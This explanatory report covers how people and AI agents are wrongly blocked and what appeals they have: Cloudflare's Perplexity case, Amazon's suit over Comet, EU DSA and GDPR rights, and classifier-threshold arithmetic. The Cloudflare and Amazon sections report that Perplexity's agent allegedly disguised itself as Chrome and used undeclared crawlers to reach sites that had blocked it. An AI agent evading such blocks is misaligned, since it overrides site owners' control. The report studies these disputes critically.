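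None of this explains why OpenAI gives refused applicants no reasons and no review of the decision. It might fear teaching impostors how to pass, but it could tell applicants that a document was unreadable or a company name did not match without revealing how it detects forgeries.

Outside bodies could do part of the verification. Anthropic already accepts accreditations from professional organisations as proof that a testing firm is genuine, and AI companies could agree on which proofs to accept. Each company would still decide how much access to give, much as each mail server decides how to treat an allowlisted sender. Testers currently have to satisfy each company separately, and even within Anthropic, approval for a Claude account doesn't carry over to the same customer's account on the developer platform.

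## Blocking AI agents on the web: Cloudflare and Perplexity

An AI company's approval covers only the use of its own models. Each website can still turn away a user's AI agent, a program that visits websites and acts for the user. Many sites rely on Cloudflare to tell them which automated visitors to trust. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) reports that roughly a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare.

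In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity, whose AI answers questions by reading web pages, from its list of verified bots. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its visits to sites that had barred it. Perplexity replied that most of the traffic came from someone else.

### How a website turns an agent away

A site owner can ask bots to stay out through robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages they should not read, but bots can ignore it. A firewall can block requests by internet address or by user agent, a line of text in which the visiting program identifies itself. Because a program can write any name there, Cloudflare also scores visitors on their behavior and the networks they come from.

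This works much like a shared blocklist. Cloudflare classifies a bot once, many unrelated sites act on the result, and each site's owner can overrule it. A misclassification here can shut an agent out of a large part of the web, whereas a user banned by an AI company loses access to one service.

Cloudflare has more control than a blocklist operator, though, because its customers' traffic passes through its network and it does the blocking itself. It also chooses the default settings. According to Cloudflare, domains new to its service since 15 September 2026 have by default blocked agents on pages that show advertisements. Some owners of those sites have probably never thought about agents.

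### The test on unadvertised domains

Corral, Singhal and colleagues explain in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that the case began with complaints from Cloudflare customers. These customers had barred Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots, but Perplexity could still describe their pages.

Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could easily have discovered. It barred all bots in robots.txt and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared bots. When Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains, Perplexity described their contents in detail.

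Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared bot, requests arrived with the user agent of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. They came from several networks and from changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to identify similar requests elsewhere, and counted 3 to 6 million a day, on top of 20 to 25 million from the declared bot. When it blocked the disguised requests too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer.

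Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT's bot read the instruction in robots.txt not to crawl the site, and stopped. When Cloudflare removed that instruction and showed the bot a block page instead, it stopped again, and Cloudflare saw no further attempts under another name.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the verified list and added the disguised traffic to a ready-made rule that blocks AI crawlers, which even free customers can switch on. By then, more than 2.5 million sites were refusing AI training through either that rule or a robots.txt file that Cloudflare managed for them. Cloudflare's announcement set no end date for the penalty and no conditions for lifting it.

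### Perplexity's reply

The next day, Perplexity argued in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of Browserbase, which rents out cloud-based web browsers. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase. If so, it sent at most 1.5% of the disguised traffic.

Perplexity also objected to being called a crawler, which collects millions of pages in case someone wants them later. It said its agent fetches a page only when a person asks about it, and neither stores the page nor trains on it. On this view, a site that blocks the agent is blocking a reader. Perplexity also pointed out that Google lets user-triggered fetches override robots.txt.

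### Which side the evidence supports

Perplexity may well be right about the volume. TollBit (2025), a report from a company that sells publishers tools for managing AI traffic, describes visits from rented cloud browsers, including Browserbase's, as indistinguishable from ordinary human visits. A method for recognising one customer's traffic could easily count another's by mistake. Cloudflare published its totals without the underlying request logs, so outsiders can't check them.

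The reply does not explain the test domains. Their contents appeared in Perplexity's answers, so Perplexity must have obtained them, and 45,000 requests a day is far more than it would need to read a few small sites. If it read them through Browserbase, the visits were still Perplexity's. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Perplexity at least sometimes got into sites that had blocked it by a route that hid its name, which is a narrower accusation than Cloudflare's.

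The argument about agents has some force here too, because a person had asked about each domain, so the test cannot show that Perplexity crawls hidden sites unprompted. A user's request might excuse ignoring robots.txt, a convention written for crawlers, but it is a poor excuse for returning with a bot that identifies itself as Chrome after a firewall has refused the declared one. ChatGPT's bot, which also fetches pages for users, did not do this.

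The test domains resemble spam traps because nobody has an innocent reason to come across either, although Cloudflare's staff prompted the visits to the domains, while spam reaches a trap uninvited. The domains give better evidence of who was responsible. A spam trap records only the address that connected, which strangers may share, but the domains' hidden text appeared in Perplexity's own product.

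Cloudflare had less reason to keep its test sites secret than a blocklist operator has to hide its spam traps, because new domains to replace them are cheap. It could have released the times and IP addresses of the visits to those sites for Perplexity to compare with its own records and Browserbase's. Perplexity complained that Cloudflare would not answer questions about its method. Both companies had money at stake. Perplexity needs to read other people's pages, and a month earlier Cloudflare had begun testing a system that charges AI companies for doing so.

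### Getting verified and getting back

Cloudflare's current rules, set out in *Verified bots*, require a bot to identify itself honestly and behave well. It can prove its identity with a cryptographic signature, a published list of addresses plus a stable user agent, or a DNS lookup that turns its address back into a name. Good behaviour includes obeying robots.txt, making a reasonable number of requests, and not having been seen evading site owners' wishes.

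The operator fills in a form about what the bot does, how it uses what it reads and who runs it. Until recently, an operator who heard nothing had to email support. According to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*, since 28 August 2026 operators have been able to see whether Cloudflare has accepted or rejected a submission, and why. They can also see if Cloudflare has accepted a bot but put it in a different class. They can correct a rejected submission and resubmit it, or edit an entry when their addresses change.

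Software now does most of the checking because yearly submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare has published no target for how long a decision takes.

These changes should help an operator with an outdated address list or the wrong label, but they do much less for one that Cloudflare has removed for bad behaviour. The automatic checks verify a bot's identity by confirming that its address list exists, its signature is valid and it doesn't duplicate another bot. They can't establish whether Cloudflare was right to say that a bot had evaded a block. The rules describe no appeal against removal, so an operator in Perplexity's position would presumably have to reapply or argue with support.

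An operator can also lose its status without acting dishonestly, for example if an attacker takes over its addresses. Cloudflare recently gave itself the power to remove all of an organisation's bots if the organisation breaks the rules repeatedly, or follows them with one bot while breaking them with another. The second ground closely matches the accusation against Perplexity. That ground stops a company from keeping one compliant bot for show, but a mistake about who sent some traffic could also get all of an innocent company's bots removed.

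It is unclear whether Perplexity has regained its status. Cloudflare's rules still name Perplexity's declared bot, Perplexity-User, as an example of an AI assistant, but only in a list of older categories.

### What a signature can prove

The system of signed requests is called Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* explains that the operator creates a private key, keeps it secret, and publishes a matching public key in a directory. The bot signs each request with the private key, and Cloudflare checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

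This prevents an honest bot from being blamed for what an impostor does after copying its user agent. It also lets a site recognise an agent that shares cloud addresses with abusers or has moved to new addresses.

Signatures would not have settled the 2025 dispute. The disputed requests did not truthfully identify their sender, and if Perplexity had signed its declared traffic, that would not have shown whether it had also sent the disputed requests. A signature also does not always identify the party that sent a request. For agents that run on a rented browser, Cloudflare's *The age of agents* specifies that the platform signs. A signature from Browserbase would have proved that a request came through Browserbase, but not which customer had sent it.

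Many users sharing one key pose the same problem as many users sharing one internet address. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user, so that a site could refuse one person instead of a whole platform. That would be fairer to the platform's other users, but it would tell sites more about who is visiting them.

Small developers also have trouble getting their bots trusted. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that a bot's signature is trusted only if the bot is on a list that Cloudflare curates, and that bots with too little traffic don't qualify. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* describes a newer format that lets sites import keys from several lists at once. Sites that adopt it could choose which lists to trust, as mail administrators do with blocklists.

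Identifying itself honestly also makes an agent easier to block. Browserbase's *Billions of agents, one internet* argues that agents will identify themselves only if sites don't punish them indiscriminately for it. Browserbase has an interest in saying so, but Perplexity's dispute with Amazon suggests it is right about the incentive.

### Amazon's suit over the shopping agent

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon (2025) complained in an October 2025 letter that Comet had falsely identified itself as Chrome in Amazon's store. Amazon had blocked Comet that August, and said Perplexity had released a version within 24 hours that bypassed the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the assistant identified itself.

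Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had a strong precedent in a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, against Power Ventures, which logged in to Facebook with its users' permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under this ruling a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. In March 2026 a trial judge followed the ruling and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts.

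The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. On this reasoning, the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The judges in the Power Ventures case had assumed access without discussing it.

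Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the court considered this injury vague, especially since shoppers had chosen to use the assistant. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, called the result legally and technically right. On 10 September the court refused to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

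The ruling gives agents limited protection. Smith confined it to the hacking laws and the facts before the court, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling also fits the Cloudflare dispute poorly, because the disguised requests there came from remote addresses, not from a browser on the user's computer.

Amazon soon began to rely on the terms its customers accept. On 20 September it started blocking Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse's users saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The next day Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new complaint as relying on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading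 the appeal court. Amazon might revive its hacking claim too if it can prove that Perplexity controls the assistant more directly than the judges believed.

Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see them. Even if Meta disproved the accusation, Amazon might still block Muse, because it also maintains that a business may decide whether to deal with outside agents at all. Amazon has its own AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to block competitors' agents. It needed evidence of a likely legal violation to get a court order, but it can block an agent on its own without such evidence.

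### Who can appeal for an agent

Cloudflare's forms are for the agent's operator, usually its developer. That makes sense for disputes about identity, since the developer holds the keys and the logs. The developer is in a weaker position when the complaint is about what one of its thousands of users did. It also has no right to make any site admit its agent.

Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, when Amazon blocks an agent, it is turning away the user. The user also knows best what the agent was supposed to do, but has no Cloudflare account and no form for contesting a block. An Amazon customer can complain to Amazon, but would be asking it to waive conditions the customer has accepted. Most people can visit the site themselves, which limits the harm, but someone who depends on an agent because they find websites hard to use may not be able to.

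A site's owner can let an agent in by changing a setting, without appealing to anyone. But an owner who never looks at the settings may not know that the site is turning customers away. Cloudflare says it eventually wants to give agent operators a way to ask sites for access, but it has set no date, according to PPC Land.

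## A legal right to reasons and review: the EU Digital Services Act

In the United States, a service that blocks someone in good faith has broad immunity and usually owes them no explanation. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires many online services to give reasons for a restriction and to reconsider it if the user complains. A wrong decision does not by itself break the Act. Lawmakers wrote it mainly for social networks, marketplaces and other services where people publish content, and it covers AI assistants only in part.

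### What a restricted user can demand

Suppose a social network closes a Spanish user's account over a post. Under Article 17 of the Act, the company must send the user a statement of reasons by the time the closure takes effect. The statement must include the facts the company relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automated tools, and the ways to contest the decision, and be specific enough for the user to do so effectively. Companies need not send one to spammers who post deceptive commercial material in bulk.

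Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the company free of charge. The company must explain its answer and reverse the closure if the complaint is justified. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the company may not fully automate them.

The user can also go to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21. A national regulator certifies these bodies as independent and expert. Their decisions are not binding, as the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, confirms on its page *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*. X accepts on its help page *Digital Services Act* that users may go to such a body instead of, or as well as, using its internal appeal. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user can still sue.

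Article 23 requires a platform, after a warning, to stop processing complaints for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must consider the number of unfounded complaints, their share of the person's total, and the person's apparent intention. One mistaken appeal should therefore carry no risk, although YouTube used this power for 1.5 million suspensions in half a year.

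These duties apply to different kinds of service.

| Duty | Article | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | 17 | Hosting services, which store information for users |
| Internal complaints with human involvement | 20 | Online platforms, except small firms |
| Cooperation with dispute bodies | 21 | Online platforms, except small firms |
| Measures against abusive complainants | 23 | Online platforms, except small firms |
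| Assessing and reducing risks to society, with outside audits | 34–37 | Very large platforms and search engines |

An online platform is a hosting service that also makes users' information public at their request. The Act's introductory text excludes email and private messaging from this definition, so the architects' office with the bounced invoices would gain no right of appeal. The European Commission enforces the Act against the very large services, whose monthly users equal about 10% of the EU's population (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). National authorities supervise the rest.

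### How much of an AI assistant the Act covers

Conversations with an assistant are normally private, so most use of one does not look like publishing. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* describes the company's DSA reports as covering "certain features" of Claude.ai. The overview of the first report, which covers May to December 2025, does not list those features, but it mentions blocking illegal web addresses through an outside search provider, which suggests that web search is one of them. It also mentions action against accounts. A European banned over an ordinary conversation can't tell from this whether the Act applies to the ban.

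The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. This status brings extra duties, which OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet, but does little for banned users. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function alone in the six months to September. Anthropic put its own total "well below" the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

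*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the new duties as risk assessments, measures to reduce those risks, independent audits, data access for researchers, and public reporting. The list doesn't include the right to file an internal complaint or the right to go to a dispute body, because the Act gives those rights to users of online platforms, not search engines. Someone banned from ChatGPT in February 2027 will therefore have no clearer right of appeal than someone banned today. OpenAI will have to assess risks to fundamental rights and could count wrongful bans among those risks, but that would not reopen any particular account.

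The position could change if regulators classify more of ChatGPT as hosting. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT already qualifies as hosting because it stores people's prompts. They add that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure and can share, resemble a platform. If storing prompts counts as hosting, OpenAI owes a statement of reasons for far more bans. If sharing custom GPTs makes ChatGPT a platform, the rules on complaints and dispute bodies would also apply, at least to that part of the service. They concede that scholars disagree about how to classify even ordinary search engines.

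A wider definition would still miss many AI bans, because the right to complain covers only decisions about information the user provided. ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a paper by the certified dispute bodies, accepts that some bans for conduct fall outside this right. Its examples include running multiple accounts to inflate engagement, using third-party tools that bypass security, and logging in from flagged infrastructure. Bans over third-party agent programs or an unsupported country could well fall into these groups, as could Google's suspension of Noah Dunnagan over linked accounts. The recruiter who pasted candidates' CVs into ChatGPT would have a better claim, since OpenAI apparently objected to the text.

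### When the GDPR might apply to a ban

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may help where the Digital Services Act does not, because it does not depend on whether a service is a platform. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Losing a paid account that someone needs for work probably qualifies as a significant effect, and ending the contract is arguably a legal effect. A single blocked reply or a switch to a weaker model almost certainly is neither.

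Whether a ban was solely automated depends on what the company's staff did. OpenAI says trained staff assess flagged accounts, at least in cases about violence, and a real assessment would take the ban outside Article 22. European regulators say in their guidance that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud with little more than symbolic human involvement. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a ban if an employee almost always follows the classifier's score.

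Companies may still automate such decisions when a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An AI company with millions of customers could plausibly rely on its contract. But it would then have to let a banned user ask for a person to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. It would normally have a month to respond. A user who gets no proper answer can go to a data protection authority, whose orders are binding. The right belongs to individuals, so a company that loses its corporate account, as Belo did, could not use it.

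### What the dispute bodies' figures mean

Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified in Ireland, publishes some of the most detailed figures. According to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), it received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 74% of the time. It handles cases about Facebook, Google Maps, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, so a user banned from ChatGPT or Claude cannot appeal to it.

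The 74% figure is weak evidence about wrongful bans because many disputes come from people who want a platform to remove someone else's post, and a ruling in their favor means the platform was too lenient. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) separates the main kinds of dispute for an earlier, overlapping year.

| What the platform did | Cases decided after seeing the content | Decided against the platform |
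|---|---|---|
| Left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The overall rate that year was 59%, and a change in the mix of cases probably explains much of the later rise to 74%. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* reports that the later figures include more than 1,000 cases of suspected scams left online, 86% of which broke the platforms' rules. The previous report had only 45 such cases.

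In the earlier year, Appeals Centre Europe made 7,378 decisions, or 72% of its total, without reviewing the evidence. These were default decisions for the user, which it may make if a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days. Adding them to the 1,714 cases it decided against platforms on the merits would give users a success rate of 88%. That figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to send content and does not establish that they were wrong, just as e360's default judgment did not establish that Spamhaus had been wrong.

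Suspended users were the least likely to get a real review. More than 5,000 of their disputes were eligible, but Appeals Centre Europe examined the content in under 3% of them. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the user's profile description. The 35% overturn rate therefore covers only the cases that platforms chose or managed to document. It is too low for suspensions in general if platforms more readily produce evidence of blatant violations, and too high if people with good cases are more likely to seek outside review.

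The same problem appears at User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work at User Rights, reports that the body found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified in 2025. But in disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply that content, it based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user. In cases with a substantive legal review, it found 72.1% of platform decisions unjustified. That rate is still high, but it too covers only users who pursued an outside complaint.

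### Meta's bans and the meaning of human review

In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI more power to judge which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts cases that the New York Times investigated. One involves Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta marked their Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. They appealed, and a week later Meta refused, telling them, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

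That was true only of Meta's own process, if at all. As users in the EU, the Hansons could take the dispute to an outside body, and Article 20 requires a platform to tell users about this option when it answers a complaint. If the rest of Meta's message left it out, Meta broke that rule.

It is harder to tell whether Meta also broke the rule on human review. The rejection the Hansons received looked automated, but a person could have sent the same standard message. Article 20's wording also lets a company argue that employees who design the system and check samples of its work are supervising its decisions. This reading would make the ban on solely automated decisions nearly meaningless, because every automated system has someone in charge of it. It makes more sense to read the article as requiring a person to help decide each complaint.

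A petition with more than 60,000 signatures calls on Meta to give reasons for its bans and to have people, not software, decide appeals. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about.

If Meta's figures are right, they are a good reason to use software for the first decision but a weaker reason to use it for the appeal. An appeal is only useful if it catches mistakes in the first decision, and two similar systems will often misread the same account in the same way. A person who makes more mistakes than the software overall may still catch some of those errors, especially after reading the user's explanation.

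Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. An employee with the login records and permission to reverse the ban could presumably have settled the matter quickly, while one who saw only the offending images and an instruction to confirm or reject them would probably have upheld the ban. Both would count as human reviewers, so a useful legal standard has to cover what the reviewer can see and change.

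### Who should pay for a second opinion

Eleven certified dispute bodies were operating by September 2026. All were free to users, and the platform paid even when it won. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this arrangement encourages a large number of disputes at the expense of quality. They write from experience with a platform industry partnership, but a serious experiment supports their argument.

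In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec simulated content moderation in a laboratory game. Adding an outside dispute process made the simulated platforms' decisions more accurate. In their version, however, rulings were binding and complainants paid a noticeable fee. The platform refunded the fee and paid the dispute body only if the complaint succeeded.

The Act lets dispute bodies charge users a nominal fee, which users get back if they win. Users choose which body hears their case, so a body that charges loses business to the others. Appeals Centre Europe announced a five-euro fee but never collected it. Hungary's body charged about ten euros until March 2026. Google, Meta and TikTok have warned that the system is open to abuse, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity*.

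Platforms can reduce the bill by correcting more of their own mistakes. In 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, the platform changed its decision before any ruling. Platforms should probably have resolved many of those disputes in the internal appeal. The bodies also turn away many claims. User Rights, for example, found 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible. A small refundable fee still seems sensible because it would discourage mass complaints. Five euros would hardly deter someone who had lost a $200 subscription, though it might deter the owner of a free account, who has less at stake but may be just as innocent.

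### Rulings that a platform can ignore

Lawmakers made the rulings non-binding because experts feared that private bodies would otherwise replace the courts. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, but Meta did so in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases involving TikTok and under 7% of those involving Meta.

A mail administrator can let a sender's message through by ignoring a blocklist, whereas a platform that ignores a dispute body keeps the user locked out.

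Still, the rulings have some indirect force. Platforms must publish the share they implement. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* points out that Article 35 of the Act lists implementing the rulings as a way for the largest platforms to reduce risks to society. Eder and colleagues add that a well-reasoned ruling can help a user decide whether to go to court. All this has so far had little effect on Meta, and a default ruling is especially easy to ignore because nobody has examined the facts.

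The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study that the European Commission published in November, concluded that the system works but depends on clearer law and good-faith cooperation. Binding rulings would reduce that dependence, but they would also give real power to organisations that platforms pay and users choose, so independence and a proper review of the evidence would matter much more.

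### Standard replies and secret evidence

A company can send a statement of reasons that explains almost nothing. The ODS Network reproduces a reply in which a platform told a certified dispute body that a user's behaviour was to blame under its "account integrity and authenticity" policies. The reply identified no post, specific rule or evidence, and the network points out that Meta has no single policy by that name. An ordinary user is unlikely to get a better answer than the dispute body did.

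Other institutions resist challenges in similar ways. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 disputes over AI systems and found that organisations denied responsibility, restricted who could complain, and delayed. Pi and colleagues selected prominent, well-documented cases, so their study shows which tactics exist but not how common they are.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that not every automated decision needs a full technical explanation. Companies could instead publish stable principles, send a short letter in plain language when the consequences are serious, and offer a credible second look. Abiri draws on research showing that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they understand the reasons. But acceptance is a weak test when a ban is wrongful, because an innocent user may give up after receiving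 a polite letter. A better test is whether the letter contains a fact the user can check, such as the date of the alleged offence.

More detailed reasons could also teach abusers how to avoid detection. The Act reduces this risk because a statement of reasons must cover the facts, the rule and the use of automation, but not the classifier's threshold or its other signals. A fraudster could still learn something from the date or the message. The company could withhold those from the user and show them to an outside reviewer, who could test the accusation without publishing the evidence, whereas email has no such arrangement for evidence from spam traps.

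This only works if companies hand over the evidence, and so far they often have not. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content in the latest reporting year and received two. Platforms say they are unsure whether privacy law lets them share surrounding material, while the dispute bodies argue that the GDPR permits it. Disputes over AI accounts would be more sensitive, because the evidence might be a long private conversation, a client's unrepaired security flaw or instructions for making a toxin. In its May report, Appeals Centre Europe excluded disputes about hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material. An innocent user facing either problem may need an outside reviewer more than most, but would have to take the dispute to a different body.

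## Weighing wrongful flags against abuse prevented

A reviewer corrects one wrongful ban at a time, but the number of innocent people flagged depends largely on where the company sets its classifier's cut-off. To choose a sensible cut-off, the company has to consider how common the abuse is, how much harm it does, and how much a mistaken flag harms the person flagged.

### Why a good classifier can be wrong half the time

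Suppose an AI company has 10 million accounts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, belong to abusers. Its classifier catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 abusers and 9,990 innocent users, so fewer than half of its flags are right.

The result changes enormously with the share of abusers, even though the classifier stays the same.

| Abusive accounts | Abusers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Flags that are right |
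|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 | 9,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The number of innocent users flagged barely changes between rows, because nearly everyone is innocent in all of them. The calculation is quick with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is abusive by 90% ÷ 0.1%, or 900, so odds of 1 to 999 before the flag become 900 to 999 after it.

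A company therefore cannot work out how often its flags are wrong from the false positive rate alone. A flag is also more likely to be right for some users than for others. Accounts registered in bulk yesterday may well include 10% abusers, while customers who have paid for two years surely include far fewer. For very rare offences, such as seeking help with a biological weapon, nearly all flags will be wrong even if the classifier is excellent. Whether the company should still act on them depends on the stakes.

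### When a flag justifies a penalty

Let p be the probability that a flagged user is an abuser, C the cost of stopping an innocent user, and H the harm from leaving an abuser alone. If the company acts, it stops an innocent user with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. If it does nothing, the expected harm is p × H. Acting is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

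p > C / (C + H)

If acting against an innocent user is as bad as leaving an abuser alone, the company should act only when the user is more likely guilty than innocent. If leaving an abuser alone is 99 times worse, a 1% chance of guilt is enough. The dollar values in this table are invented.

| Decision | C | H | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a message as spam | $10 | $0.10 | 99% |
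| Hold a payment that may be fraudulent | $20 | $500 | 4% |
| Stop one reply that may help build a biological weapon | $5 | $1 million | 0.0005% |
| Ban the user permanently after stopping that reply | $2,000 | $10,000 | 17% |

A mail server should be nearly certain that a message is spam before rejecting it, because a recipient can delete spam in a second, while losing an invoice may be expensive. A payment check briefly delays an honest customer and may prevent a large theft. In the weapon example, the $1 million is the expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance that the reply leads to an attack costing $1 trillion.

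In the last row, the user and request are the same, but the company has already stopped the reply and prevented most of the harm, so a ban prevents only what the person might do later. This reduces H to $10,000, assuming a 1 in 100 chance that an attacker would get past the classifier on another attempt. A ban also hurts an innocent user more, because they lose the whole account instead of one answer. If 8% of flags are right, as in the fourth row of the earlier table, the company should stop the reply but not ban the user.

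Nobody knows H for biological weapons to within a factor of a thousand. This hardly matters for the stopped reply, because the threshold is still just 0.5% even if H is only $1,000. For the ban, changing H by a factor of a thousand in either direction puts the threshold anywhere from 0.02% to 99.5%, so the formula gives almost no guidance. This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer the milder measure, which the company can also reverse more completely.

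Anthropic's treatment of biology questions on Claude Fable 5 broadly follows this logic. Sending a blocked question to a weaker model keeps C low, because most users still get an answer. Anthropic also compared the broad block with delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months until the classifier improved, an option the formula leaves out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking. In the formula, a more capable model raises H and lowers the threshold.

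H should include only harm that the block prevents. Otherwise, a large enough H can seem to justify blocking almost anything. Blocking the technique that got past Fable 5's safeguards in June probably prevented little harm, because Anthropic found that weaker models, including other companies', could identify the same vulnerabilities.

C may also be much larger, because the calculation has to include rare disasters caused by wrongly stopped replies as well as those caused by abuse. $5 is reasonable for a curious student but too low for a team whose vaccine arrives a month late. If one wrongly stopped reply in a million delayed a treatment by enough to cost $10 billion, that would add $10,000 to the average C. The threshold for stopping a reply would then rise from 0.0005% to about 1%.

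### When an appeal stage pays

An appeal lets some innocent users return sooner, but it also lets some abusers back in and costs money to run. Suppose a share a of wrongly banned users appeal and reviewers restore a share r of them, saving each one S. A share b of banned abusers also appeal, and reviewers mistakenly restore a share m of them. H is now the harm each restored abuser does before the company catches them again, and each review costs k. With p as the share of bans that are correct, the appeal stage pays when

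(1 − p) × a × r × S > p × b × m × H + k × [(1 − p) × a + p × b]

Weighing an appeals process means comparing what innocent users gain per ban with the harm from mistaken restorations plus the cost of reading everyone's appeals.

Suppose the company in the first example bans all 18,990 flagged accounts. Half of the innocent users appeal, reviewers restore 80% of those who do, and each restoration saves $500. One fifth of the abusers appeal, 5% of those fool the reviewer, and each one who does then causes $5,000 of harm. Each review costs $10.

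Reviewers restore 3,996 innocent users, which saves those users about $2 million in total. They also restore 90 abusers, who do $450,000 of harm, and the 6,795 reviews cost about $68,000. The net benefit of the appeal stage is therefore almost $1.5 million. Its costs would exceed its benefits only if each restored abuser did more than about $21,000 of harm.

The harm from restoring a user with access to dangerous biological knowledge might easily exceed that figure. But the company could reopen the account and leave the biology block in place. The user would get back their files and most of the service, and a mistaken restoration would do much less harm.

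The appeal stage looks worse when a larger share of flags is correct. If 10% of accounts are abusive, the company bans 900,000 abusers and 9,000 innocent users. At the same appeal rates, 180,000 abusers and 4,500 innocent users appeal. Even if restoring abusers caused no extra harm, because they could just as easily have opened new accounts, the reviews would cost $1.85 million and save innocent users only $1.8 million.

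Yet catching 900,000 real abusers does not weaken a wrongly banned user's claim to a hearing. The calculation lets small savings elsewhere cancel out a serious loss to one person, which is hard to defend when the penalty is permanent. It does show that the company needs a cheap way to find the 4,500 innocent appellants among the 180,000 others.

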